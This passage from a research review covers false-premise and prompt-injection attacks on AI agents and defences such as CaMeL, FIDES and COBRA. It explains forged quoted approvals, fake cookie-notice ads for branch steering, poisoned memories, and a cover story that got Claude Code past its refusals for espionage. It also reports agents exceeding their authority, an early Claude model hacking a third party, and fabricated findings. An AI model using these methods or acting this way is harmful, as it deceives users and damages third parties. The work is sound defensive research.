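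In this version, the agents favoured their own group, choosing option 4.2 on average. When the researchers told them the other group was entirely human, the average rose to 6.7 and the favouritism disappeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when they believe a human is present.

The attack removed that belief. One version changed the agent's profile, the description of itself and its situation that it consults for every decision. This lowered the average only to 6.4, and the effect faded as the agent reconsidered. Another version added a sentence to each of the agent's notes, saying in effect that the other party was not human. This lowered the average to 3.1 and kept it low. The agent then favoured its own group even more than when it was openly dealing with other agents.

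A filter that checked for unverified claims about identity before the agent saved a note brought the choices back to about 7. Wang and colleagues call the filter a minimal prototype and tested it only on a small scale. The attacker also needs to be able to change the profile or every new note, which requires far more access than sending an email. No real people took part, so the agents' "false" belief was true. The experiment still shows that the belief changes how the agents behave, but it tested only how they share points in a game, not how they make decisions that could hurt someone.

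### Agents that warned others about a trap

An agent may recognise a falsehood or a trap and still act on it later. *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* (Adrien, 2026) reports on a September 2026 experiment that ran eight virtual worlds, each with ten agents, for 16 days. The experiment used Emergence World, a simulation platform whose agents have more than 120 tools and three kinds of lasting memory, according to *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted malicious instructions, spread false information, and gave agents access to one another's private memories. None of the worlds withstood all three attacks.

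Some agents recognised the malicious instructions as dangerous and warned their neighbours, but sometimes kept interacting with the instructions. Some of the instructions ended up in the agents' memories. In one case, agents visited a malicious web address they had stored about 46 hours earlier, which a test that ended soon after the attack would have missed.

Adrien does not explain why the agents went back after recognising the danger. They may have stored the address and the warning separately, so that a later search returned only the address. To stop acting on a bad memory, an agent has to delete it, attach the warning to it, or check it again before use. It also has to drop any plans that already depend on that memory.

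In every world that received the false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking, and could then pass it on to others as true. Being better at recognizing false information would help those agents only if they recognized it before acting. The researchers designed the worlds to expose weaknesses, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how common they would be in ordinary use.

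## Planners kept away from untrusted data, from 2025

Most of the defences described so far for language-model agents need a model to recognise a falsehood or a planted instruction. An attacker can keep rewriting the text until the model misses it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the rewriting. PIGuard, a classifier built to spot injected text, stopped every attack on a fixed list against an agent running GPT-4o-mini. When another model revised the attacks, given only whether each attempt had worked, 28.0% succeeded.

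A planner that never reads the attacker's text cannot be persuaded by it. The case for this design is that ordinary software enforces the separation, so the protection doesn't depend on a model's judgement and also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic arrangement, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, but never sees emails, web pages or other outside material. A quarantined model reads that material and answers questions about it, but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the answers in named variables, and the privileged model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

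### CaMeL and FIDES

In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the privileged model turns the request into a complete program in restricted Python before the agent reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program. Untrusted data cannot add an action to the program or change the order of its steps, a property called control-flow integrity.

Fixed steps can still use false values. If the program sends a message to an address found in an email, whoever wrote the email can choose the address. This is a data-flow attack. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against policies written as short Python functions. For instance, a policy can stop the agent from sending a confidential document to anyone not permitted to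 read it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through an email plan of this kind in a formal language. The recipient's address stays marked as untrusted because the quarantined model extracted it from an untrusted email. A theorem guarantees that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. The theorem doesn't protect the address, so a policy has to determine whether the agent may use it.

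*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presented Microsoft's FIDES, which chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and treats anything derived from both as untrusted. It hides untrusted tool results in variables to keep the planner's context trusted. The planner can open a variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and FIDES then uses its security policies to block consequential actions such as bank transfers.

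FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a short list. Such an answer cannot contain an instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to read it and still act.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. An unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attacks, while FIDES carried out 21 without its policies and none with them. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with its policies, but the researchers discounted these after inspecting them. They exclude attacks that change the text an agent writes without changing its actions or leaking secrets, so a false statement in a summary would not count. They acknowledge that a malicious email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

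### One short plan

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the three latest emails and, if one requests a meeting, to add it to the calendar. The task comes from Costa and colleagues. A planner in the style of CaMeL might write:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
asked = ask_quarantined("Does an email request a meeting?", emails)
if asked:
    details = ask_quarantined("Extract date, time and guests", emails)
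    add_to_calendar(details)
```

An email that orders the agent to forward the whole mailbox will fail. The order may fully control the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tool for sending email, and the program has no step that sends one. For the same reason, no email can make this agent delete a file or open a website.

The sender can still control whether the first answer is yes, and what date, time and guests the program enters. If the sender falsely writes that a client wants to meet on Friday, the agent books Friday. Restricting the first answer to yes or no stops it from carrying an instruction, but a false answer can still be enough for a premise attack. If the delivery robot is programmed to take the detour when the main road is blocked, the attacker only has to change a no to a yes.

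A policy could require the meeting details to come from a trusted source, but it would then reject genuine requests along with false ones, since both arrive by email. The next section covers this objection.

### What isolation costs

Running on GPT-4o with its policies switched on, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of the harmless tasks across AgentDojo's four settings, while an unprotected agent completed 70% to 99%. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that the drop in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

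Even with better planning, an isolated planner cannot complete some tasks, because they require it to see the data. Costa and colleagues put 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks in this category. In many of these, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on agents in general succeed much more often on requests like these, where the content determines what the agent does. Isolation therefore rules out many of the tasks on which agents most need protection. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on open-ended tasks that include helpful instructions from outside sources, and nearly all the defences with near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks struggled.

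An agent can also ask the user to approve an action that its policies would block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES. Its planner knows the policies and can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Prudentia cut interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. But endorsing an email relabels it as trusted, so a user who endorses a false one also waives the checks on the actions that follow from it.

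### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

Tools such as "send email" have a fixed meaning, so a planner can use them without looking at anything. Many newer agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They normally look at the screen again before each action, which an isolated planner cannot do.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write instructions in advance for every situation it could foresee. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, observes, verifies and then acts. A quarantined vision model describes the screen. A quarantined model then checks the description against a hypothesis the planner wrote beforehand, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The interpreter uses the result to select a branch, and only then clicks or types. The vision model also supplies the coordinates for each click.

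The resulting plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half the steps were fallbacks that went unused in any given run.

Foerster and colleagues report that the system retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation in one attempt. With Claude as its vision model, CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of them when allowed up to five attempts at each, but the extra attempts help only a user who can tell which one worked. On the first attempt, it solved 31, or 28%.

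The reported gain of up to 19% for smaller models has the same problem. The small model UI-TARS solved 60 of 339 tasks in one attempt on its own but 51 inside CaMeL-NOVA, which needed more attempts to overtake it. Still, the results show that an agent can do a fair amount of computer work without its planner seeing the screen, which many researchers had thought impractical. The choice of vision model made little difference, so most of the room for improvement is in the planner.

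### Branch steering

CaMeL-NOVA gets its verdicts and coordinates from a model that looks at pages an attacker may partly control. In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker makes this model return a false result, and the interpreter then follows a legitimate branch that serves the attacker.

Their main example uses cookie notices, which block so many websites that almost any browsing plan includes a step to find and accept one. The attacker buys an advertisement and draws a fake cookie notice in it. The vision model returns the location of the fake notice, the agent clicks, and the browser opens the attacker's site. Every step matches the plan, because the planner did intend the agent to click on a cookie notice, but the agent acts on the false premise that the advertisement is one.

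With no extra defence, the attack worked every time the plan handled cookies in roughly the usual way. It failed when the planner searched only for buttons, because an image advertisement cannot contain a real button. If the first website checks where its advertisements lead, the attacker can route the agent through a second site that doesn't, because the plan will look for a cookie notice there too.

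The researchers tried two checks. In the first, another model compared the proposed click with the page's code, where a standard Google advertisement sits inside a frame labelled "Advertisement". In the second, a model from a different company also examined the screenshot. They tested this second check on a type of advertisement that lets the attacker write code.

| Check | Attack | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
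|---|---|---|---|
| Page's code | Fake notice in an image advertisement | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Page's code and a second look at the screenshot | Fake notice in an advertisement with its own code | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

Ten runs are too few to give precise rates, but neither check was close to reliable. Each also disrupted ordinary browsing by wrongly flagging three of the eight browser tasks. Using both checks raised token use (tokens are the units of text that models process) to 6.6 times that of an undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL-NOVA alone.

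Both checks rely on data an attacker can manipulate. An attacker who can write the advertisement's code can replace the "Advertisement" frame with one that looks like a cookie notice, so that the code matches the picture. The second vision model receives the same screenshot as the first, and therefore the same false information.

A second attack hides the deception better. The researchers calculated a pattern of pixels for a banner on drugs.com. The user wanted the natural products database, but the pattern made UI-TARS return the location of a particular drug's link, with the plausible explanation that the drug was a natural product. The link was genuine and the banner looked like noise, so the attack got past both checks. The researchers demonstrated the attack on one page, and they needed access to the model's internals to calculate the pattern.

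Even so, control-flow integrity limits the damage. An attacker can send the agent to a malicious site with one false answer about a common page element. But the attacker cannot add a transfer to a plan that has none, so stealing money requires a user who has already asked for one. It also requires at least two false answers that fit together, one about the recipient and one about the confirm button.

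### What a policy can do about a click

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies, so their results describe isolation without its second layer of protection. They omitted the policies because actions on a screen provide little information to check. A policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a policy for clicking gets only a pair of coordinates, and the same click might close a notice on one page and confirm a payment on another. Checking where the coordinates came from doesn't help either, because they always come from a model looking at an untrusted screen. A policy that required trusted coordinates would therefore forbid every click.

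Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, first measured how much isolation helps on its own. On 74 attacks from their benchmark, STEER-Bench, CaMeL-NOVA failed 65 times (87.8%) and an ordinary agent 67 times (90.5%). Puzzlingly, CaMeL-NOVA also failed on 89% of the nine of these attacks that tried to add an action outside the plan, which control-flow integrity should make impossible. On another benchmark, OS-Harm, CaMeL-NOVA stopped all 51 attacks.

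Their own system, COBRA, checks the web request that a click produces, not the click itself. The planner decides in advance which sites, operations and values each branch of the plan may use, and a proxy blocks any request that doesn't fit. Suppose the user asks the agent to post a comment on GitLab, a code-sharing site. If a click would instead register a new access key, it produces a different request, which the proxy blocks.

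To do this, COBRA needs an approved list of the operations each website offers. Without one, it can check only which site the agent contacts. In one test without the lists, all 14 attacks that stayed on the permitted site succeeded. With the lists, COBRA blocked those 14 and five others that used outside sites. Few websites publish such lists. A tool that generates them automatically covered every operation needed in 18 of 25 browser tasks.

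COBRA stopped all 199 attack runs in STEER-Bench and blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs. But the researchers built the benchmark around COBRA's protections, so the perfect score mostly shows that each protection works as intended. In a separate check of 30 cases, the planner wrote limits that were too loose in one case and too strict in another.

Task completion also falls less than in the first study, though the drop is still substantial. With up to five attempts at each of 361 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA.

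Zingrillo and colleagues state that COBRA does not establish whether a branch's condition is true. If a user has authorised both the main road and the detour, a false traffic report can still determine which one the agent takes, because both routes satisfy the limits. Some values never reach the proxy. A checkout request may list the items but not the total price, so COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement could imitate it.

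When a critical value could come only from an untrusted page, COBRA is supposed to ask the user for it before starting. It did so in 20 of 22 such cases. This defense relies on the user already knowing the correct value, such as a delivery address. In a follow-up with 11 tasks, COBRA completed 10 when the simulated user supplied the missing value. It completed none when the user told it to use the record on file instead, and stopped safely each time.

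### False claims against a trusted record

Where tools do have clear meanings, researchers can test CaMeL's policies directly against false premises, as Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Instruction Override*, using simulated office, software and marketplace settings. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute using the marketplace's order record, which authorises a refund of $899.99, while the buyer's evidence puts it at $1,074.99.

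For each of 90 cases, the researchers wrote several attacks aimed at the same harmful outcome. Some ordered the agent to pursue a new objective, such as paying the higher amount. Others misrepresented the current state, for example by claiming that $1,074.99 was the authorised total. Others invented rules, consequences or limits on what the agent could do, or reinterpreted the genuine figures. The researchers tested five models as agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. The table gives average percentages for four of the conditions.

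| Defence | Attacks on the objective that succeeded | False statements about the state that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Removing suspected injections (DRIFT's isolator) | 2.4 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
| Restricting tool calls (Progent) | 12.4 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
| CaMeL with data policies | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

DRIFT's isolator removed most of the injected instructions but left many of the false statements, which read like ordinary evidence. Progent's restrictions hardly helped, because the agent needed the refund tool and the attack changed only the amount. CaMeL did equally well against both kinds of attack. Its policies required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, so the wording of the buyer's claim made no difference.

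CaMeL also failed at nearly seven-eighths of the harmless tasks, so much of its apparent security may come from rarely finishing any task, including an attacker's. Compared with no defence, it cut completed tasks to about a seventh and successful attacks, averaged over all types, to about a thirteenth. The larger fall in attacks suggests that the policies helped too. Stronger planners might complete more of the tasks, as o1 did with FIDES.

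Every case in this benchmark also has a trusted record or procedure that settles the matter, and the user's request points to it. Zhang and colleagues exclude false statements from a source meant to answer the question. They call these statements misinformation and say that detecting them ordinarily takes independent evidence. The delivery robot's traffic service is such a source. CaMeL could correctly record that the report came from the traffic service, but that would not reveal that the report was false and the road was clear.

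## Claims of authority that an agent cannot check, from late 2025

Agents plan from claims about road conditions, such as the delivery robot's traffic report, and also from claims about people, such as whom they are working for and what that person has approved. An agent often has no record to check claims about people against, and a false one can make a harmful action look like part of the job.

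### A break-in presented as a security test

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

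Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators avoided these refusals by claiming to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and persuading Claude that it was doing defensive testing. (In a shorter account, Anthropic writes that they told Claude it was the employee.) Companies hire firms to attack their systems, and a hired tester takes many of the same steps as a thief. Claude could therefore be mistaken about whom it was working for even if everything it believed about the servers it scanned was correct.

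The case fits the definition of a premise attack only loosely, because the user who lied also set the goal. Besides the cover story, the operators used software that split each attack into small tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two methods, so we can't tell how much the cover story contributed. The attack eventually triggered detection because it went on for so long, and a pattern across thousands of requests can reveal a purpose that isn't visible in any single request.

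Claude's errors limited the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries. The operators had to check its results to avoid planning from false premises themselves.

*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent researchers disputed how unprecedented the attack was. Misuse of Claude for cyber operations has continued, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

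An agent can also mistakenly believe its actions are part of an authorised test, even when nobody has lied to it. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) describes a January 2026 security evaluation that Anthropic had connected to the open internet by mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system, gained administrator access and read personal information, believing that the test authorised all of it. After investigating such incidents, Anthropic added to its pre-release tests a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the systems it is permitted to use.

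### Approvals that nobody gave

A stranger can make the same kind of claim by email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but it told the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a website, and said the assistant had "full authorization" to do so. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails. OpenAI says that filters usually miss such attacks because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

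In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that the most capable attacks will generally supply a false fact, such as an approval, that would make the action the attacker wants appropriate if it were true. A defence that separates instructions from data does not address this problem, because the agent still has to decide whether the action is appropriate, and that depends on facts about the situation.

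They describe those facts using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, and each flow has five parameters. The table applies these parameters to a visit to a doctor and to one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test scenarios, in which a manager called Michelle has an AI email assistant.

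| Parameter | A patient describes symptoms to a doctor | The assistant confirms to HR that Michelle's team did its training |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | Michelle, through her assistant |
| Recipient | The doctor | The HR department |
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The patient | Michelle's team |
| Type of information | Symptoms | Training attendance |
| Transmission principle (the condition on which it flows) | In confidence | With Michelle's approval |

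Changing one parameter can make a proper flow improper. The doctor may not pass the symptoms to the patient's employer, and the assistant should not send the confirmation if Michelle never approved it. An attacker who forges her approval falsifies only the last row and leaves the first four unchanged.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider three ways to exploit this. An attacker can misrepresent a parameter, argue that the norm permits the action, or mix a permitted request with a forbidden one.

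The first experiment tested whether existing detectors notice a false approval, using pairs of nearly identical business emails. The attack version included a clause claiming that someone had already authorized the assistant to act. The harmless version replaced it with a neutral clause of similar length, often an invitation for the assistant to reply. Both versions mentioned the assistant, so detectors could not tell them apart by that word alone.

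Two injection detectors had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless email, and guessing scores 0.5. One detector may have scored below 0.5 because the rules for writing the attacks forbade any direct request to the assistant, while the harmless emails could contain one. A detector looking for instructions could therefore find more of them in the harmless emails.

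### Emails that improve with practice

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in only 0.67% of cases when attacked with the prewritten emails. The researchers then let another copy of the model revise the emails, using the target's standing instructions and, after each failure, a third model's advice on what had gone wrong. The attacking copy had three separate series of up to 15 emails in each of 150 scenarios. At least one email succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

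Michelle's scenario shows how the revisions worked. She had asked Claude only to summarize new HR emails about training. In the prewritten attack, the sender claimed that a colleague in Compliance had authorized her assistant to send acknowledgements. Claude told Michelle about the claim and refused to act on it.

The attacker then placed a forged message from Michelle below the new email, as if quoting an earlier exchange. The forged message said that her assistant handled routine acknowledgements. Claude now repeated this to Michelle as something she had written, and offered to send the confirmation. The next version referred more vaguely to standard HR matters, and Claude objected that an audit record was too formal to count as one. In the third version, the forged message specifically mentioned training confirmations and the sender added that other department heads had already replied,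 and Claude sent the confirmation.

The attackers most often forged a quotation. Claude had been willing to doubt a sender's account of what Michelle wanted, but it treated text under her name as her own words. In another version, the attackers forged a message from the user and dated it later than a genuine restriction, so that it seemed to lift the restriction.

Practice explains only part of the improvement. The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, probably because the attacker's instructions recommended forged quotations.

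Some features of the test made the target easier to attack. The target had standing instructions to act directly when sending was appropriate and not to ask the user first, which removed the simplest way of checking an approval. The attacker could also see how the target responded to each attempt, which a real attacker seldom could. But an attacker can practise on one model and send the finished email to another. When the researchers did this without further revision, the best emails fooled Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 89.3% and GPT-5.4 63.3%.

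The researchers also tried attacks that argued about the norm without inventing any approval. These rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke the rules by claiming the user's consent, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as a rough illustration. In one attack that followed the rules, the sender asked for confirmation that the user would moderate a conference panel. In the eighth email, the sender supplied a finished reply, said the user was in meetings all day, and described the task as exactly what assistants are for. The assistant sent the reply. Even this attack relied partly on a claim the assistant could not check, that the user was busy.

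### What earlier requests teach an agent

Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. In another experiment, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, such as pulling standard financial reports. The same colleague later asked for something else, such as approving an expense, which the agent should have checked with the user. In some runs, the agent had first handled one to ten legitimate requests from that colleague.

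The researchers built these 300 scenarios to test whether a run of routine requests would lead an agent to exceed its authority. The routine requests instead made agents less likely to do so, as the first two columns of figures below show. They seem to have served as examples of what the user had in mind. The agents still carried out 93 to 94% of permitted requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act.

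The last two columns come from a test of mixed requests. In one of its 100 scenarios, a lawyer lets the assistant update case records for the firm's paralegals. A paralegal forwards an email thread and asks the assistant to update a record and to tell an outside law firm that a contract clause is acceptable. Only the record update is within the assistant's authority. In half the runs, the lawyer had also said that any message to outside lawyers needed approval. All figures are the percentage of scenarios in which the agent exceeded its authority, and a dash marks a model with no reported result.

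| Model | New kind of request, no history | New kind of request, with history | Mixed requests, no stated limit | Mixed requests, stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9 | 7.0 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2 | 24.5 | 34 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 24.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65 | 12 |

History helps only if it is genuine. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes the early requests could teach the agent a broader idea of its authority. Stored claims carry a similar risk. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), an attacker planted a single statement that a user called Alice had become an administrator. The memory system Mem0 saved it as a dated fact, and the agent then granted Alice every request an administrator could make.

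### Why no policy avoids both errors

Better judgement would have helped in many of these tests, but even perfect judgement is sometimes not enough. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove this by comparing two situations that look the same to the agent.

In the first situation, which they call w⁺, Michelle really did write the quoted message, so sending the confirmation is appropriate. In the second, w⁻, an attacker forged it, so sending is inappropriate. What the agent observes in a situation w has two parts:

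O(w) = (z(w), u(w))

Here z(w) is everything the agent has verified, and u(w) is everything else, including the text of the email. The observation covers all the information the agent has when it decides, including its memory and the results of any checks. Suppose the attacker can produce the same u in w⁻ as the agent would see in w⁺, and nothing in z contradicts it. Then O(w⁺) and O(w⁻) are the same observation, o.

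A policy gives the probability of acting after each observation. Let p be the probability that it acts after o. Because the agent observes o in both situations, it acts with probability p in both. Its chance of wrongly acting in w⁻ is therefore p, and its chance of wrongly refusing in w⁺ is 1 − p. The two add up to 1:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors must therefore have a probability of one half or more. A policy that always makes the same choice after o is certain to be wrong in one of the situations. More intelligence doesn't change this, since however an agent reasons about o, it ends up with some value of p. The undetectable attacks on learned policies also work because an agent cannot respond differently to identical observations.

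The proof fixes the sum of the two error rates, but it leaves the agent free to choose the cheaper error. Let q be the share of such emails that are forged, L the cost of wrongly acting, and C the cost of wrongly refusing. The average cost per email is

qpL + (1 − q)(1 − p)C

The expected harm is linear in p, so it is lowest at p = 0 or p = 1, and acting at random is never better than the better of always acting and always refusing. If one email in 100 is forged, the agent should act unless wrongly acting does more than 99 times as much harm as wrongly refusing. If one in 10 is forged, that threshold falls to 9 times. An agent known to act on such emails will also attract more forgeries.

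### What the proof leaves open

Whether a pair like w⁺ and w⁻ exists in a given deployment depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. The proof does not establish that every deployment has one. The word "always" in the paper's title, softened there by "may", rests on a further argument. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such pairs to become more common as agents work more independently, because attackers can invent an unlimited variety of situations and each method of verification covers only some of them. This forecast is plausible, but it does not follow from the proof.

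A new means of verification can let an agent distinguish a particular pair of cases that previously looked the same. If Michelle's assistant can search her sent mail, it will find the quoted message in w⁺ but not in w⁻, so it can act in the first case and refuse in the second. The attacker would then have to get into her account to make the two cases look the same again. Asking Michelle would also settle the matter, but it would interrupt her.

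A digital credential, like CaMeL's records of where data came from, can identify the source of a claim without showing that the claim is true. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes earlier work on an insider with valid credentials whose false documents pass every provenance check. The proof also assumes the norm, so it cannot help when people disagree about what an assistant should do without asking.

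### Unverified claims where the records settle the matter

In some jobs, verified records already determine the right decision, so the proof does not apply and a model should not be deceived. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on decisions of this kind, in which they approve or deny refunds, insurance claims and similar requests. Each model received written criteria, a fact sheet labelled as verified, and a note from the customer labelled as unverified. The researchers wrote 130 requests that each lacked one required item, so the correct decision was always to deny them.

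In one case, a kitchen cabinet fell and broke a stand mixer and some plates, but the insurer had no proof that the customer owned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied the claim. The customer then replied that a receipt was attached, although nothing was, and Claude approved the claim because the customer had "now supplied a store receipt". When the same message arrived as the note on a new copy of the claim, Claude denied that claim and called the receipt unverified.

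The table shows the percentage of initially denied requests that the models then wrongly approved. In the first column, the false claim came with a new copy of the request. In the second, the same words came as a reply to the denial. In the third, the model's standing instructions also stated that everything the customer writes is unverified.

| Model | Claim on a new request | Claim after a denial | Claim after a denial, with the instruction |
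|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 39.2 | 85.4 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | 19.6 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 8.6 | 44.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 3.0 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, no reasoning | 36.2 | 80.3 | 58.7 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning | 46.7 | 95.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

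Customers who only pleaded or politely persisted after a denial had almost no success. The models may have treated a later message as newer than the fact sheet. Approvals fell when Yao and colleagues added a line saying that someone had rechecked the records and found them unchanged. A separate test compared making the same claim in the request with making it in a later message. With the line added, a significant difference remained only for Seed with reasoning. The forged message that seemed to lift Michelle-style restrictions because it carried a later date may have exploited the same tendency.

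A forged approval from a supervisor had a large effect in only one of the nine settings. Seed approved 42.1% of the requests that contained one when it used reasoning, compared with 3.6% when it did not. Reasoning usually made the other models less likely to be fooled by a single false fact, so its effect depends on the model and the false claim.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model in the study, approved none of the requests under any attack. However, the researchers had used it and one other model to help select the cases, and they tested it less extensively. Still, the result suggests that a strong model can keep track of which statements are verified when the prompt labels them clearly, though Michelle's assistant had no such labels.

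The instruction made one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, less likely to approve valid requests. When the fact sheet confirmed the missing item, the model should have approved the request, but the instruction lowered its approval rate from 86.2% to 76.7% without reasoning and from 93.1% to 86.2% with it. Yao and colleagues recommend sending new evidence through a verification system, which adds it to the fact sheet only after confirming it. Unlike added suspicion, this gives the reviewer a way to tell honest customers from dishonest ones.

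### Limiting what a false belief can do

Many engineers respond that an agent doesn't have to recognise every lie if it can do little harm when deceived. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). Its main response is to limit the damage. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer's software caps the refunds any customer can receive. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) likewise argues for least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs.

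In the cost formula above, such a cap reduces L but not p. If one refund claim in 100 is false, believing every claim is better than refusing them all, as long as a false claim costs less than 99 times as much as turning away an honest customer. A low enough cap keeps L below that level, so the agent can stay useful even if it is sometimes deceived. The cap must also cover repeated claims, because someone with 1,000 false accounts can still take $50,000 under a limit of $50 per customer.

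Limits work best when software can recognise the forbidden action without knowing whether a claim is true. The lawyer's rule about outside law firms suits this approach, because a program can check the recipient's address and hold the message for approval. GPT-5.2 broke that kind of rule in 12% of scenarios even when the user had stated it, but it could not have sent a message that the program held. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard, Safe Url. When the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

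Michelle's case is harder to guard against because her assistant needs permission to send email, the recipient is a colleague, and the message is routine. A rule strict enough to stop the forged request would also stop the genuine one, unless it used new information obtained by asking Michelle or checking her sent mail. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor outside the agent, argues that isolation limits where an agent's actions can reach but not what it does with the access it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that filtering text without limiting authority treats only a symptom, and that limiting authority addresses only part of the cause unless the system also tracks untrusted influence.

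Measurements from realistic software do not yet show how much permissions help. For *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 46 attack scenarios around ten existing agent applications, including a banking assistant and an online shop. To succeed, an attack had to deceive the agent and get past the application's own permissions and procedures. Four automated attack services succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of cases, and all four failed in 28 of the scenarios. Zhou and colleagues designed the benchmark to compare the services and did not repeat the attacks with the permissions removed, so the failures could be due to good permissions, a model that is hard to deceive or weak attacks.

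Permissions also protect only against people who cannot change them. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators ran Claude in their own software and chose its tools, so they could have removed a cap like the one on refunds. The remaining obstacles were Claude's training, which they got around by misleading Claude, and Anthropic's monitoring, which led the company to ban their accounts.

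## Errors in models that predict what an action will do

An agent that is right about the present can still be wrong about what its actions will do. For example, a robot might know that a bridge is icy but still expect to brake normally. Researchers have begun to use learned simulators, which are models trained to predict how an environment will respond to an action. An attacker can look for actions whose results the simulator predicts incorrectly.

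### From games to terminals

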